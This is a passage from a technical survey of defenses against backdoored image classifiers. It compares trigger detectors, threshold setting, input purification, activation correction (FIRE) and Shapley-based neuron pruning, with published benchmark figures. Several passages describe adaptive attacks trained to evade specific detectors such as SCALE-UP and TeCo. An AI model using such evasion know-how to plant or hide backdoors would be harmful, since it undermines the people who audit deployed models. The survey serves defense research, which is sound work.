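Like ANP, IBD-PSC cannot run on a network without batch normalization. It also depends on amplifying the right layers. When Hou and colleagues amplified every layer, the AUROC for the Blended attack fell from 0.998 to 0.664.

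*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small clean set to make a model that keeps the backdoor but loses nearly everything else it learned. The method copies the suspect model and gently fine-tunes the copy on clean images, with each label shifted to the next class. The copy soon misclassifies clean images but still gives triggered images the target label. A likely reason is that training on clean images hardly changes the neurons that respond to the trigger, which also makes fine-tuning a weak repair.

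A second copy, fine-tuned on the correct labels, keeps its ordinary abilities and loses part of the backdoor. For each input x, the detector takes the suspect model's label ỹ and compares how strongly the two copies support it:

score = confidence of the correctly tuned copy in ỹ / confidence of the wrongly tuned copy in ỹ

A low score suggests that the input contains a trigger. Suppose the suspect model labels a triggered image of a dog "airplane". If the correctly tuned copy gives that label a confidence of 0.20 and the wrongly tuned copy gives it 0.95, the score is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. For a real image of an airplane, the two confidences might be 0.95 and 0.05, for a score of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

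Xie and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 against WaNet on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. Their detector could catch over 97% of triggered images while flagging fewer than 1% of clean ones. The method doesn't assume a particular trigger shape, but it works only if the backdoor survives the training on wrong labels. An attacker might keep the backdoor from surviving by building it from the same neurons as ordinary recognition, as in the attack on fine-pruning described earlier. Xie and colleagues tested seven attacks designed to evade defenses, including one aimed at BaDExpert, and describe their detector as considerably resilient to them.

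### How the detectors compare

The defender's access rules out some of the detectors before accuracy matters.

| Detector | What it disturbs | Suspicious score | Access needed | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Image, by blending | Low entropy | Class probabilities | Images to blend and to set the threshold |
| SCALE-UP | Image, by multiplying pixels | Stable label | Labels | None, or some per class |
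| TeCo | Image, by 15 corruptions | Uneven severities | Labels | None |
| IBD-PSC | Normalization layers | Stable confidence | Weights | About 100 images |
| BaDExpert | Whole model, by fine-tuning | Wrongly tuned copy agrees | Weights | A small labeled set |

Hou and colleagues ran four of the five on the same backdoored ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists AUROC, then F1. The last attack's trigger is a 16-degree rotation.

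| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.931 / 0.842 | 0.962 / 0.913 | 0.998 / 0.970 | 1.000 / 0.967 |
| Blended | 0.453 / 0.114 | 0.644 / 0.453 | 0.675 / 0.678 | 0.998 / 0.960 |
| Input-Aware | 0.962 / 0.907 | 0.967 / 0.869 | 0.909 / 0.920 | 0.983 / 0.952 |
| WaNet | 0.469 / 0.125 | 0.672 / 0.529 | 0.923 / 0.915 | 0.984 / 0.956 |
| SSBA | 0.364 / 0.526 | 0.942 / 0.894 | 0.901 / 0.942 | 1.000 / 0.986 |
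| Rotation | 0.449 / 0.258 | 0.959 / 0.911 | 0.914 / 0.673 | 0.999 / 0.966 |

All four detectors do well against BadNets, but only IBD-PSC does well against Blended, which was also the hardest attack to repair with little clean data. For a defender who sees only labels, neither SCALE-UP nor TeCo is clearly better in this comparison, because TeCo has a large lead on WaNet and SCALE-UP has a smaller one on SSBA and rotation. Hou and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.731 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, which is too low, since their seven individual results average 0.874.

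These numbers can differ a lot between papers, even on CIFAR-10 with networks of the same family. STRIP's AUROC against Input-Aware is 0.962 in the table, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.283. For TeCo against Blended, Liu and colleagues measured 0.935, while Hou and colleagues found 0.675. For SCALE-UP against WaNet, Guo and colleagues report 0.925 with clean data, while Hou and colleagues found 0.672. Differences in training may explain part of this. For example, Guo and colleagues trained most of their networks without random crops and flips, while Hou and colleagues used both. Each paper also reports that its own detector is the best overall, so independent re-tests are a better guide. These exist for SCALE-UP and BaDExpert.

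Detection performance also varies with the type of network. On Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP's average AUROC with clean data was 0.909 on a ResNet and 0.887 on VGG-19. For the SSBA attack, it fell from 0.949 on the ResNet to 0.836 on VGG-19. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on residual networks and transformers but not on VGG networks, so their averages may not apply to a VGG model.

An attacker who controls the training can also train the model to evade a particular detector. Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets network to give amplified triggered images their true labels, which cut SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. The trigger then stopped working when they added a little random noise to the image, so a defender could counter this attack by adding noise to every input. Liu and colleagues adapted SSBA to evade TeCo on CIFAR-10. The AUROC dropped from 0.868 to 0.591, the attack success rate from 97.2% to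 91.7% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.8%. Many attackers would accept the losses in success rate and clean accuracy, though Liu and colleagues emphasize them. The same change was much less effective on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91. IBD-PSC was harder to evade, with an AUROC of 0.819 against the strongest adapted version of WaNet.

*TED++* (2025) is a newer detector for defenders who have the weights. It checks an input at each layer of the network and assumes at least two clean images per class, which is 20 images on CIFAR-10 and 400 on a dataset with 200 classes. IBD-PSC used 100 on both. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) is a newer alternative to SCALE-UP and TeCo for black-box access. It combines detection with purification and aims at a wider range of triggers than small patches.

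### Setting the threshold

A defender with clean data can choose how many false alarms to accept. For STRIP, Gao and colleagues compute the entropy of many clean images, assume the values are normally distributed, and set the threshold so that 1% of them should fall below it. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which put the threshold at 0.28. The assumption fails at very low false-alarm rates. When they aimed for 0.05% on MNIST, the threshold was negative, so no input could fall below it, because entropy is never negative.

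Counting false alarms directly avoids that assumption but takes more images. Among 100 clean images, a 1% rate is just one false alarm. If a detector flags none of 300 clean images, the defender can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The images should come from the same source as the live inputs. The defender should also count false alarms for each class, because a detector with an acceptable average rate can still reject most clean images of one class. With SCALE-UP, that class may well be the target label.

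With five copies and no correction for class, SCALE-UP's score can take only six values, so moving the threshold by one step may change the false-alarm rate a great deal.

Without clean data, the defender has to take a threshold from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues set TeCo's threshold to 1 in every test and measured how often it correctly classified inputs as clean or triggered, using test sets in which about half the images were triggered. Accuracy averaged 79% for convolutional networks, ranging from 65% on Tiny ImageNet to 92% on GTSRB. Using the mean score of ten clean images as the threshold raised the average to 90%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 78%. The mean is risky because a large share of clean images can score above it.

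As with repairs, a defender can tune the threshold on a similar model with a known backdoor. When Liu and colleagues tuned TeCo on BadNets and applied the same threshold to six other attacks, it caught 95% of triggered images on average and flagged 15% of clean ones. The defender can also flag a fixed share of traffic, such as the most suspicious 1%. This limits how many alarms someone has to check, but it produces alarms even when nobody is attacking.

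The threshold also has to work for a model that may have no backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored models to a clean GTSRB network, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. They suggest using this to test a model, since flagging so many trusted images would point to a clean network. IBD-PSC, with its threshold fixed at 0.9, flagged 2% to 3% of images on clean CIFAR-10 networks and 6% to 7% on clean GTSRB networks.

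Error rates with similar names are not always comparable across these papers. Gao and colleagues use "false acceptance rate" for the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses, while Liu and colleagues use "FAR" for the share of clean inputs that it flags.

### When few inputs carry a trigger

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them, or 100, carry a trigger. A detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and flags 5% of clean ones will flag 95 triggered inputs and 495 clean ones. That makes 590 alarms, of which about 16% are right. In general,

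precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the triggered share of traffic, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The table applies the same detector to different traffic.

| Triggered share of traffic | Alarms per 10,000 inputs | Correct alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% | 0.28 |
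| 0.1% | about 509 | about 10 | 2% | 0.04 |

F1 falls from 0.95 in the first row to 0.28 in the third although the detector is the same, so published F1 scores can be misleading. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on 10,000 clean and 9,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images, as if an attacker sent almost half of all traffic. With the same type of network throughout and the best threshold for each attack, TeCo caught about 97% of the triggered images and flagged about 12% of the clean ones. If 1% of inputs were triggered, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct at those rates. About half of BaDExpert's alarms would be correct at the same 1% share, based on the rates Xie and colleagues report for it against WaNet.

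Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision more than raising the detection rate does. In the 1% example, catching every triggered input would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. Abbasi and colleagues mention detectors with provable limits on false positives, but even a guaranteed rate of 5% would leave most alarms wrong when triggers are rare. Requiring two detectors to agree could help. If each had the rates in the example and their errors were independent, they would jointly flag about 90 triggered inputs and 25 clean ones, so 78% of alarms would be right. In practice, detectors' errors probably overlap, especially when the detectors are as similar as SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC.

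Whether a precision of 16% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged inputs. Automatic rejection would turn away 495 legitimate inputs to stop 95 attacks, and five attacks would still get through. Human review is often more practical. In the earlier online marketplace example, staff would check 590 pictures instead of 10,000. If they label a flagged picture themselves, the attack fails even when the trigger is invisible.

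Low precision is more serious for a repair that treats flagged inputs as examples of the attack. In the 1% example, 84% of the flagged inputs would be clean. A method that looks for neurons responding unusually to flagged inputs would find a weaker difference, and might remove neurons the model needs. If most false alarms came from the target class, as can happen with SCALE-UP, the repair could damage that class most. Five of the 9,410 inputs that pass would still carry a trigger, so they are not entirely clean data either.

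A defender can use separate thresholds for screening and repair. Screening has to catch most triggered inputs, so it has to accept some false alarms. Repair may need only a few reliable examples, so it can use a much stricter threshold and wait until enough inputs are flagged. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were triggered, a threshold that caught half of them and flagged 0.1% of clean inputs would select about 50 triggered inputs and 10 clean ones. Guan and colleagues detect triggered inputs by pruning the network, then use those inputs to repair it.

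## Correcting the answer to a triggered input without changing the weights

Rejecting a suspicious input works only if the system can do without an answer. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the car still needs the true label right away, so it can't ignore the sign or wait for a person to look at the picture.

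A defender can try to recover the correct label for a triggered image by changing either the image or the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Input purification alters the image to destroy a possible trigger and then classifies the result as usual, so it needs only the model's outputs. To correct activations, the defender must be able to read and change them while the model runs.

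Since the car needs the true label, robust accuracy (the share of triggered inputs labeled correctly) matters more here than ASR.

### Purifying the image

The simplest purification method is ShrinkPad. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, observed that a backdoor may fail to activate when the trigger's position or appearance differs from that used in training. ShrinkPad therefore shrinks the image slightly and pads it back to its original size, which moves and distorts the trigger. An attacker can prepare for this by randomly transforming the triggered images before training on them.

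In *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) present ZIP, which destroys more of the image by blurring it, then tries to restore it with a pretrained diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The blur should remove the trigger, and the diffusion model should bring back the detail the classifier needs.

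BDMAE, introduced in *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023), replaces only the parts of an image that look suspicious. It divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, hides a random 75% of them, and restores the picture with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches. It repeats this with different random masks. A patch gets a high suspicion score if its restored version looks very different from the original, or if hiding it tends to change the classifier's label. BDMAE then refines these scores, assuming that a trigger's patches lie next to each other, and replaces the patches that score highest.

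*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) also blurs the image but gives the restoration model more guidance. An image-tagging network first describes the unblurred input in words and numerical features. A text-to-image diffusion model then rebuilds the picture from the blurred copy and this description. In one example, a trigger makes the classifier label a church "dog", but the tags still include "church", "tower" and "spire", and none mentions a dog. The defender has to trust the tagging network, which could have a backdoor of its own.

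Yu and colleagues compared the four methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 network. Each attack column in the table lists ASR, then robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the average over five backdoored models, and the times are for larger images (256 by 256 pixels).

| Defense | BadNets (patch) | Blended (cartoon overlay) | WaNet (warp) | Clean accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
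| None | 100% / 10% | 99.6% / 10.3% | 99.8% / 10.1% | 89.4% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 2.9% / 57.9% | 1.6% / 51.7% | 13.2% / 53.5% | 65.3% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 0.7% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 2.8% | 57.3% / 32.6% | 88.3% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 0.9% / 82.1% | 1.2% / 75.8% | 9.1% / 55.8% | 75.7% | 1.04 |
| SemPurify | 0.9% / 86.2% | 2.4% / 83.2% | 1.4% / 82.1% | 86.3% | 0.51 |

The robust accuracy of about 10% without a defense comes from images of the target class, which this test set includes.

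BDMAE handles the patch well but fails on the overlay, because the overlay covers the whole picture and leaves no separate region to replace. Sun and colleagues say they focus on local triggers. Their tests include an attack called Blended, but its trigger is a patch of faint noise in the lower right corner. BDMAE can also damage clean images when there are many classes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.3% to 69.5%, and to 59.0% with a smaller autoencoder.

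ShrinkPad stops the network from predicting the target label, but the new prediction is often wrong too. The networks in the three attack columns apparently classify shrunken images poorly, since their clean accuracy also fell to between 58% and 60%. Yu and colleagues tested a fourth network, whose attacker had transformed images during training. ShrinkPad hardly reduced its clean accuracy, which stayed at 91.5%, but the ASR also stayed high, at 91.1%. A network trained to recognize resized objects may also recognize resized triggers.

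SemPurify has the best overall results in this comparison, but they come from the paper that proposes it. It lowers clean accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on traffic signs. The patches in the CIFAR-10 tests were only 2 by 2 pixels, and larger ones may survive a blur. In *Beyond Small Patches*, ZIP left an ASR of 5.56% for BadNets with 3 by 3 patches and 39.12% with 7 by 7 patches. Patch size may also help explain why Ahlers and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of only 27.19% for ZIP against BadNets on CIFAR-10, compared with the 82.1% in the table. SemPurify starts with the same kind of blur as ZIP, so a defender who expects large patches should test it on those.

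### Testing one region at a time

TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches*, looks for regions whose removal changes the classifier's answer. It needs no clean images and no access to the weights:

1. Cut the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. Ignore regions larger than a quarter of the image, which probably show the main object or the background.
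2. Use a separate pretrained network to compute a list of features, z, for each remaining region.
3. Paint over one region at a time to make an altered image x̃ᵢ for each region i. For small images, a classical algorithm fills the gap from neighboring pixels. For large ones, a diffusion model generates a plausible replacement.
4. Send each altered image to the classifier f, and flag region i if f(x̃ᵢ) ≠ f(x).
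5. Merge the flagged regions, paint over all of them in the original image, and return the classifier's label for the result.
6. Store the features of flagged and unflagged regions in two caches. If a region in a later image closely matches a stored one, reuse the earlier decision and skip the test.

TRIM compares an input's features z with a stored list z′ by computing exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This similarity equals 1 for identical features, and TRIM reuses a decision when it exceeds 0.9.

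One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a cassette player with a yellow square in the corner. The backdoored classifier labels it "tench", a fish. Painting over the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and several other regions leaves the label unchanged. When TRIM paints over the yellow square, the label becomes "cassette player".

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average ASR from 97.94% to 3.77%, while average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, the average ASR fell from 78.45% to 5.06%, but one of the five attacks had an ASR of only 10.46% before any defense, so it barely tested TRIM. TRIM also worked when the target label depended on the true one, with an average ASR of 4.56% on CIFAR-10. This is expected, since step 4 checks for any change of label rather than a particular target. The main comparisons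 don't include robust accuracy, so they don't show how often the corrected label was right.

The five attacks include one called Blended, for which the ASR fell from 100% to 6.13%. But the triggers in this comparison measured 3 by 3 pixels, so this was presumably a small, semi-transparent patch rather than an overlay on the whole image. The paper's claim to make no assumptions about a trigger's type, shape or location is therefore untested for image-wide triggers. TRIM would probably fail against an image-wide overlay or warp, because painting over one region leaves the trigger everywhere else, and step 1 discards any region big enough to contain most of it.

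The per-image triggers of Input-Aware were the hardest to defend against in the tests, where TRIM cut their ASR from 98.12% to 16.34%. The paper suggests that such triggers rarely match anything in the cache and are harder to isolate as a region. Two triggers in one image could also be a problem, because if each is strong enough to produce the target label alone, painting over either one leaves the label unchanged and TRIM flags neither. In the paper's test with two triggers, the ASR still fell to 3.45%, so one of them may usually have been dominant.

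TRIM's settings matter more than the paper suggests. In one series of tests on ImageNet-10, the model's clean accuracy was 79.11% without a defense. With TRIM, it fell to 73.1% with a matching threshold of 0.95, 62.0% at 0.90 and 24.9% at 0.80. A likely reason is that a lower threshold spreads one mistaken decision to many harmless regions. A defender without clean images, for whom TRIM is designed, can't measure this loss.

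TRIM's speed depends on its inpainting method. Diffusion inpainting takes about 5.9 seconds and the classical algorithm about 0.02 seconds. The paper gives 5.9 seconds as the time for one reconstruction, but it also reports a total of about 7 seconds for an image with around 52 regions, so 5.9 seconds may be the time for a whole image. The cache reduces the amount of inpainting as more images arrive. After 1,000 images, only 10% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10 still needed inpainting.

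### Pictures with many objects

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. A backdoor can make it mislabel objects, miss them, or report objects that aren't there. Purification is harder here because a blur that destroys the trigger can also erase small objects elsewhere in the picture.

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines detections from many altered copies of a picture by voting. It applies the same 15 corruptions that TeCo uses to flag triggered inputs, each at three severities, and restores all 45 copies with a diffusion model. It then runs the detector on every copy and groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. It discards groups with fewer than ten boxes and keeps the highest-confidence box from each remaining group for the final answer. Real objects tend to reappear in most copies, while the trigger's effect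 varies from copy to copy.

On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, ODPure reduced the ASR of the mislabeling backdoor in a YOLO detector from 94.6% to 1.5%. It also raised the detector's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labeling the right objects, from 0.4% to 52.0% on triggered pictures, close to a clean detector's 52.8%. ZIP reached a similar ASR of 2.8%, but a mean average precision of only 30.6%. ODPure removed all invented objects in the tests but was less successful with missing objects, reducing the ASR from 99.9% to 25.4%.

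These results are for a chessboard trigger. A plain white patch survives the corruptions much better, and ODPure reduced the ASR of the mislabeling attack with that patch only from 95.0% to 62.3%. Zeng and colleagues write that their method still cuts the ASR by over 60% for such patches, but none of their twelve detailed results shows a reduction that large. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image, and they suggest using it for offline audits and checks in the cloud.

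### Subtracting the trigger inside the network

FIRE (Ahlers et al.) assumes that a trigger shifts the network's activations in roughly the same direction for every image, so a defender who knows the shift can subtract it.

Let h(x) be the activations after some layer and g the rest of the network, so that the ordinary output is g(h(x)). With N images, each available with and without the trigger, the estimated shift is the average difference:

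b = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ with trigger) − h(xᵢ without trigger)]

The corrected output for a new triggered input x is

g(h(x) − α·b)

where α sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1.

Suppose a layer has three activations. For a picture of a dog, they are (2, 1, 0) without the trigger and (2, 1, 5) with it, a shift of (0, 0, 5). For a cat, they go from (0, 3, 1) to (1, 3, 5), a shift of (1, 0, 4). The average shift is (0.5, 0, 4.5). If a picture of a ship with the trigger produces (3, 2, 5), subtracting the average shift gives (2.5, 2, 0.5). This nearly removes the large third value, which probably caused the wrong label, and hardly changes the other two.

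Ahlers and colleagues first tested whether such a shift exists, using 100 pairs of images with known triggers. They tried the correction after the network's first convolution and after each of four blocks of layers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, whose clean accuracy was between 91% and 94%.

| Attack | No defense | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
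|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blended | 0.2% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Input-Aware | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

Every attack has at least one point in the network where subtraction works well, but the best point depends on the attack. Blended adds the same faint picture to every image, so the shift is nearly constant after the first convolution. A warp changes different pixels in each image, and its effect becomes consistent only after the second block. Input-Aware triggers look different in every image and have a common effect only near the end of the network. So the network may represent different triggers in a similar way even when no single pattern works as a trigger for all images.

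The tests covered seven attacks on each of three combinations of dataset and network. In 10 of these 21 cases, the best point brought robust accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy, or above it. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for the Input-Aware attack on traffic signs.

### Estimating the shift from live inputs

A real defender has no matched pairs. FIRE then needs a small set of clean images, 100 in the main tests, and a stream of inputs that a detector such as SCALE-UP has flagged. It treats every flagged input as triggered and combines two estimates of the shift:

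b₁ = average of h(x) over flagged inputs − average of h(x) over clean images

b₂ = average of [h(x) − h(A(x))] over flagged inputs

b = λ·b₁ + (1 − λ)·b₂

Here A blurs an image and changes its colors, on the assumption that this damages the trigger more than the object. The weight λ is 0.5. For each flagged input, FIRE updates the estimates, then applies the correction at the earliest point in the network and at successively deeper points until the label changes. It returns the first new label, or the original label if no correction changes it.

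The next table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network. FIRE learns from the stream, so the table gives its results for the first and the tenth triggered input.

| Attack | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FIRE, first input | FIRE, tenth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.4% | 27.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| Blended | 33.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| WaNet | 65.6% | 33.6% | 17.6% | 71.4% |
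| Input-Aware | 62.4% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 72.1% |
| Average of seven attacks | 58.7% | 38.7% | 21.8% | 72.8% |

By the tenth input, FIRE had higher robust accuracy than ZIP in all 21 cases and higher than ShrinkPad in 19. On the first input, ShrinkPad was better than FIRE in 17. One flagged image isn't enough to separate the trigger from the object, so subtracting b₁ also removes much of what distinguishes that image from an average one. The first triggered stop sign could therefore still cause an accident. Using ShrinkPad as the alteration A, without the clean images, may be a good compromise. With this setup, FIRE matched ShrinkPad on the first input and then improved for six of the seven attacks.

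More inputs don't always help. On traffic signs, robust accuracy against Input-Aware fell from 71.2% on the first input to 61.9% on the tenth. Accuracy is much lower when FIRE estimates the shift without pairs. Against WaNet on traffic signs, it reached 42.3% by the tenth input, compared with 96.1% when it had 100 pairs.

FIRE's results also depend on how often the detector flags clean inputs. When 20% of the flagged inputs were clean, average robust accuracy on the tenth input fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%. But in the earlier example with 1% triggered traffic, 84% of the flagged inputs were clean, so FIRE would estimate the shift mostly from clean images.

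A false alarm can also replace a clean input's correct label with a wrong one, because FIRE returns the first label that differs from the original. Ahlers and colleagues report accuracy only for triggered inputs in these tests, so they don't measure this harm.

### Choosing what to change

Some methods are too slow for a car, which travels about 14 meters per second at 50 kilometers per hour. On a data-center graphics processor, ShrinkPad took 3 to 5 milliseconds per image and FIRE took 12 to 26, during which the car would move less than half a meter. ZIP took about 1.4 seconds, during which the car would move about 20 meters, and ODPure took 15 seconds, during which it would move more than 200. SemPurify's half a second may be acceptable for an online service that checks uploaded pictures. If the defender pays for each answer from someone else's model, the number of queries matters too.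 ODPure sends 45 copies of each picture, and TRIM may send one for every region that isn't in its cache.

How much accuracy a defense loses on clean inputs depends on how many of them it processes. Purifying every input avoids relying on a detector but lowers accuracy for all users. Purifying only flagged inputs reduces accuracy less, but triggered inputs that the detector misses go uncorrected. If a detector flags 5% of clean inputs and purification lowers accuracy on those by six points, accuracy across all clean inputs falls by about 0.3 points. With the same detector, FIRE could lower that accuracy by up to five points if it changed the label of every clean input it received.

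BDMAE is a reasonable choice against small patches when the defender sees only labels, and it is faster than SemPurify. SemPurify is safer if the trigger might cover the whole image. FIRE handles patches, overlays, warps and per-image triggers, but needs access to the activations and a fairly precise detector. Ahlers and colleagues note that a backdoor with several objectives may require several shifts, which they leave to future work.

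None of these methods removes the backdoor. The correction has to run for as long as the model is in use, and anyone who can bypass the correction and send inputs directly to the model can still trigger the backdoor. A copy of the model in another product needs the same protection unless someone first removes the backdoor from the weights.

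## Finding the responsible neurons with Shapley estimates

Pruning can permanently remove a backdoor if the defender can find the neurons responsible for it. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan and colleagues needed to remove only about 1% of an image classifier's thousands of neurons. The difficulty is choosing neurons whose removal lowers ASR without reducing clean accuracy.

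In these networks, a "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is one filter and its outputs across the image. The triggered images for measuring ASR can come from trigger inversion or a detector.

### Why simpler rankings mislead

Backdoor neurons respond to the trigger, but high activation on triggered images doesn't reliably identify them. A neuron can produce a large output that later layers mostly ignore, and ordinary neurons also respond strongly because a triggered picture of a dog still shows a dog. In *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, Guan and colleagues compared pruning by activation with pruning by Shapley estimates on CIFAR-10, using images flagged by the same detector. The average ASR over seven attacks was 16.37% after pruning by activation and 2.32% after pruning by Shapley estimates. Most of the difference came from BadNets (51.53% against 2.51%),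 LF and SIG. Activation worked slightly better for WaNet and Input-Aware.

Another option is to switch off one neuron, measure ASR, switch it back on and move to the next. This measures each neuron's effect directly, but it fails when neurons can substitute for each other. Suppose a network has three neurons, A, B and C, where either A or B alone is enough to carry the backdoor and C does nothing. Removing only A or only B leaves ASR at 100% because the other still carries the backdoor, and removing C has no effect. All three neurons therefore score zero, even though A and B are responsible for the backdoor.

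Networks show milder versions of this. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, ranked neurons by their effect on ordinary accuracy and checked how well each ranking matched the best possible sets of neurons to keep. In a layer of 10 neurons, ranking by removing one neuron at a time scored 0.702, slightly above the exact Shapley value's 0.688. In a layer of 20, it scored 0.332 and a Shapley estimate scored 0.452, while the best possible fixed ranking would have scored 0.6. They suspect that larger layers have more neurons with overlapping roles. The experiment didn't involve backdoors, so it supports only the general point about ranking.

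### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are neurons, and the earnings are the network's attack success rate (ASR).

Start with the intact network and remove the neurons one by one in some order. Each neuron's contribution is the drop in ASR when it goes. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over every possible order. The example has six orders:

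| Order of removal | Drop at A | Drop at B | Drop at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **0** |

ASR falls once both A and B are removed, and each is the later of the two in half of the orders. Both now rank above C.

The same value can be written as a sum over subsets. Let V(S) be the ASR when only the neurons in the set S are still on, and let n be the number of neurons. The Shapley value of neuron i is

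φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of neurons in S. The weight in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in S remain after i has gone. For neuron A, the empty set has weight 1/3, {B} and {C} have weight 1/6 each, and {B, C} has weight 1/3. Neuron A makes a difference only when B is off, which is the case for the empty set and {C}, so its value is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Removing A from the full network tests only {B, C}, where A makes no difference.

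Four properties together single out this formula:

- **The shares sum to the whole.** All the values add up to the ASR of the full network minus the ASR with every neuron off.
- **Equal treatment.** Two neurons that have the same effect in every situation get the same value.
- **Zero for idle neurons.** A neuron that never changes ASR gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If a score is the sum of two others, a neuron's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

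*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) adapts Shapley's proof that no other formula has all four properties. The proof starts with scores that equal 1 if every neuron in some set R is on and 0 otherwise. Neurons outside R are idle and get zero. Those inside R are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each gets 1/|R|. Any other score is a weighted sum of these, so additivity fixes all its values. In the example, ASR equals the score for {A}, plus the score for {B}, minus the score for {A, B}. Neuron A therefore gets 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, as in the table.

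Because Shapley values are additive and ASR is an average over images, a defender can compute the values on separate batches of equal size and average them.

Shapley values don't determine how many neurons the defender must prune. If the backdoor needed both A and B, each would still get 1/2, but removing either one would disable it. The defender therefore has to prune neurons in ranked order and measure ASR along the way.

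### Estimating the value

A layer of just 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so nobody can try them all. Because the Shapley value is an average, a random sample of orders gives an estimate:

1. Measure the ASR of the intact network.
2. Put all the neurons in a random order.
3. Switch off the first neuron, measure ASR again and record the drop.
4. Leave that neuron off, switch off the next one, and continue to the end of the order.
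5. Switch everything back on and repeat with a new random order.
6. For each neuron, average the recorded drops.

The estimate is unbiased, so on average it equals the true Shapley value. Halving its typical error takes four times as many sampled orders.

Each measurement requires running all the triggered images through the altered network. Removing 4,000 neurons one at a time, in 50 different orders, takes 200,000 measurements. Most of them are uninformative because the network stops working long before the last neuron is removed. If the defender abandons each order after 100 removals, the 50 orders need 5,000 measurements. The actual reduction depends on how soon the network fails. In Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, one classifier broke down after losing about 10% of its filters at random and another after losing about 20%. If a network of 4,000 neurons failed after losing 10% of them,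 the 50 orders would need about 20,000 measurements.

The number of images also limits precision. With one clean image per class on CIFAR-10, the defender can add the trigger to only nine images, because the target class is excluded. ASR can then change only in steps of 11 percentage points, and the measured drop will be zero for many removals. Measuring the model's confidence in the target label would detect smaller changes. Guan and colleagues mention loss as a possible score but use ASR.

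### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou were the first to estimate these values for large image classifiers. They used ordinary accuracy as the score for Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 filters. They removed a filter by replacing its output with its average output over a set of images, because setting it to zero would also disturb the layers that follow. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

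They sped up the estimate in two ways. Once a network's accuracy had fallen below a threshold, they counted every later contribution in that order as zero without measuring it. They also used a method for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of finding the best of many options by trying them. For each neuron, the method keeps a range that probably contains the true value. To find the top 100 neurons, it continues measuring only those whose range includes the current 100th-highest estimate, since the others are already clearly in or out of the top 100.

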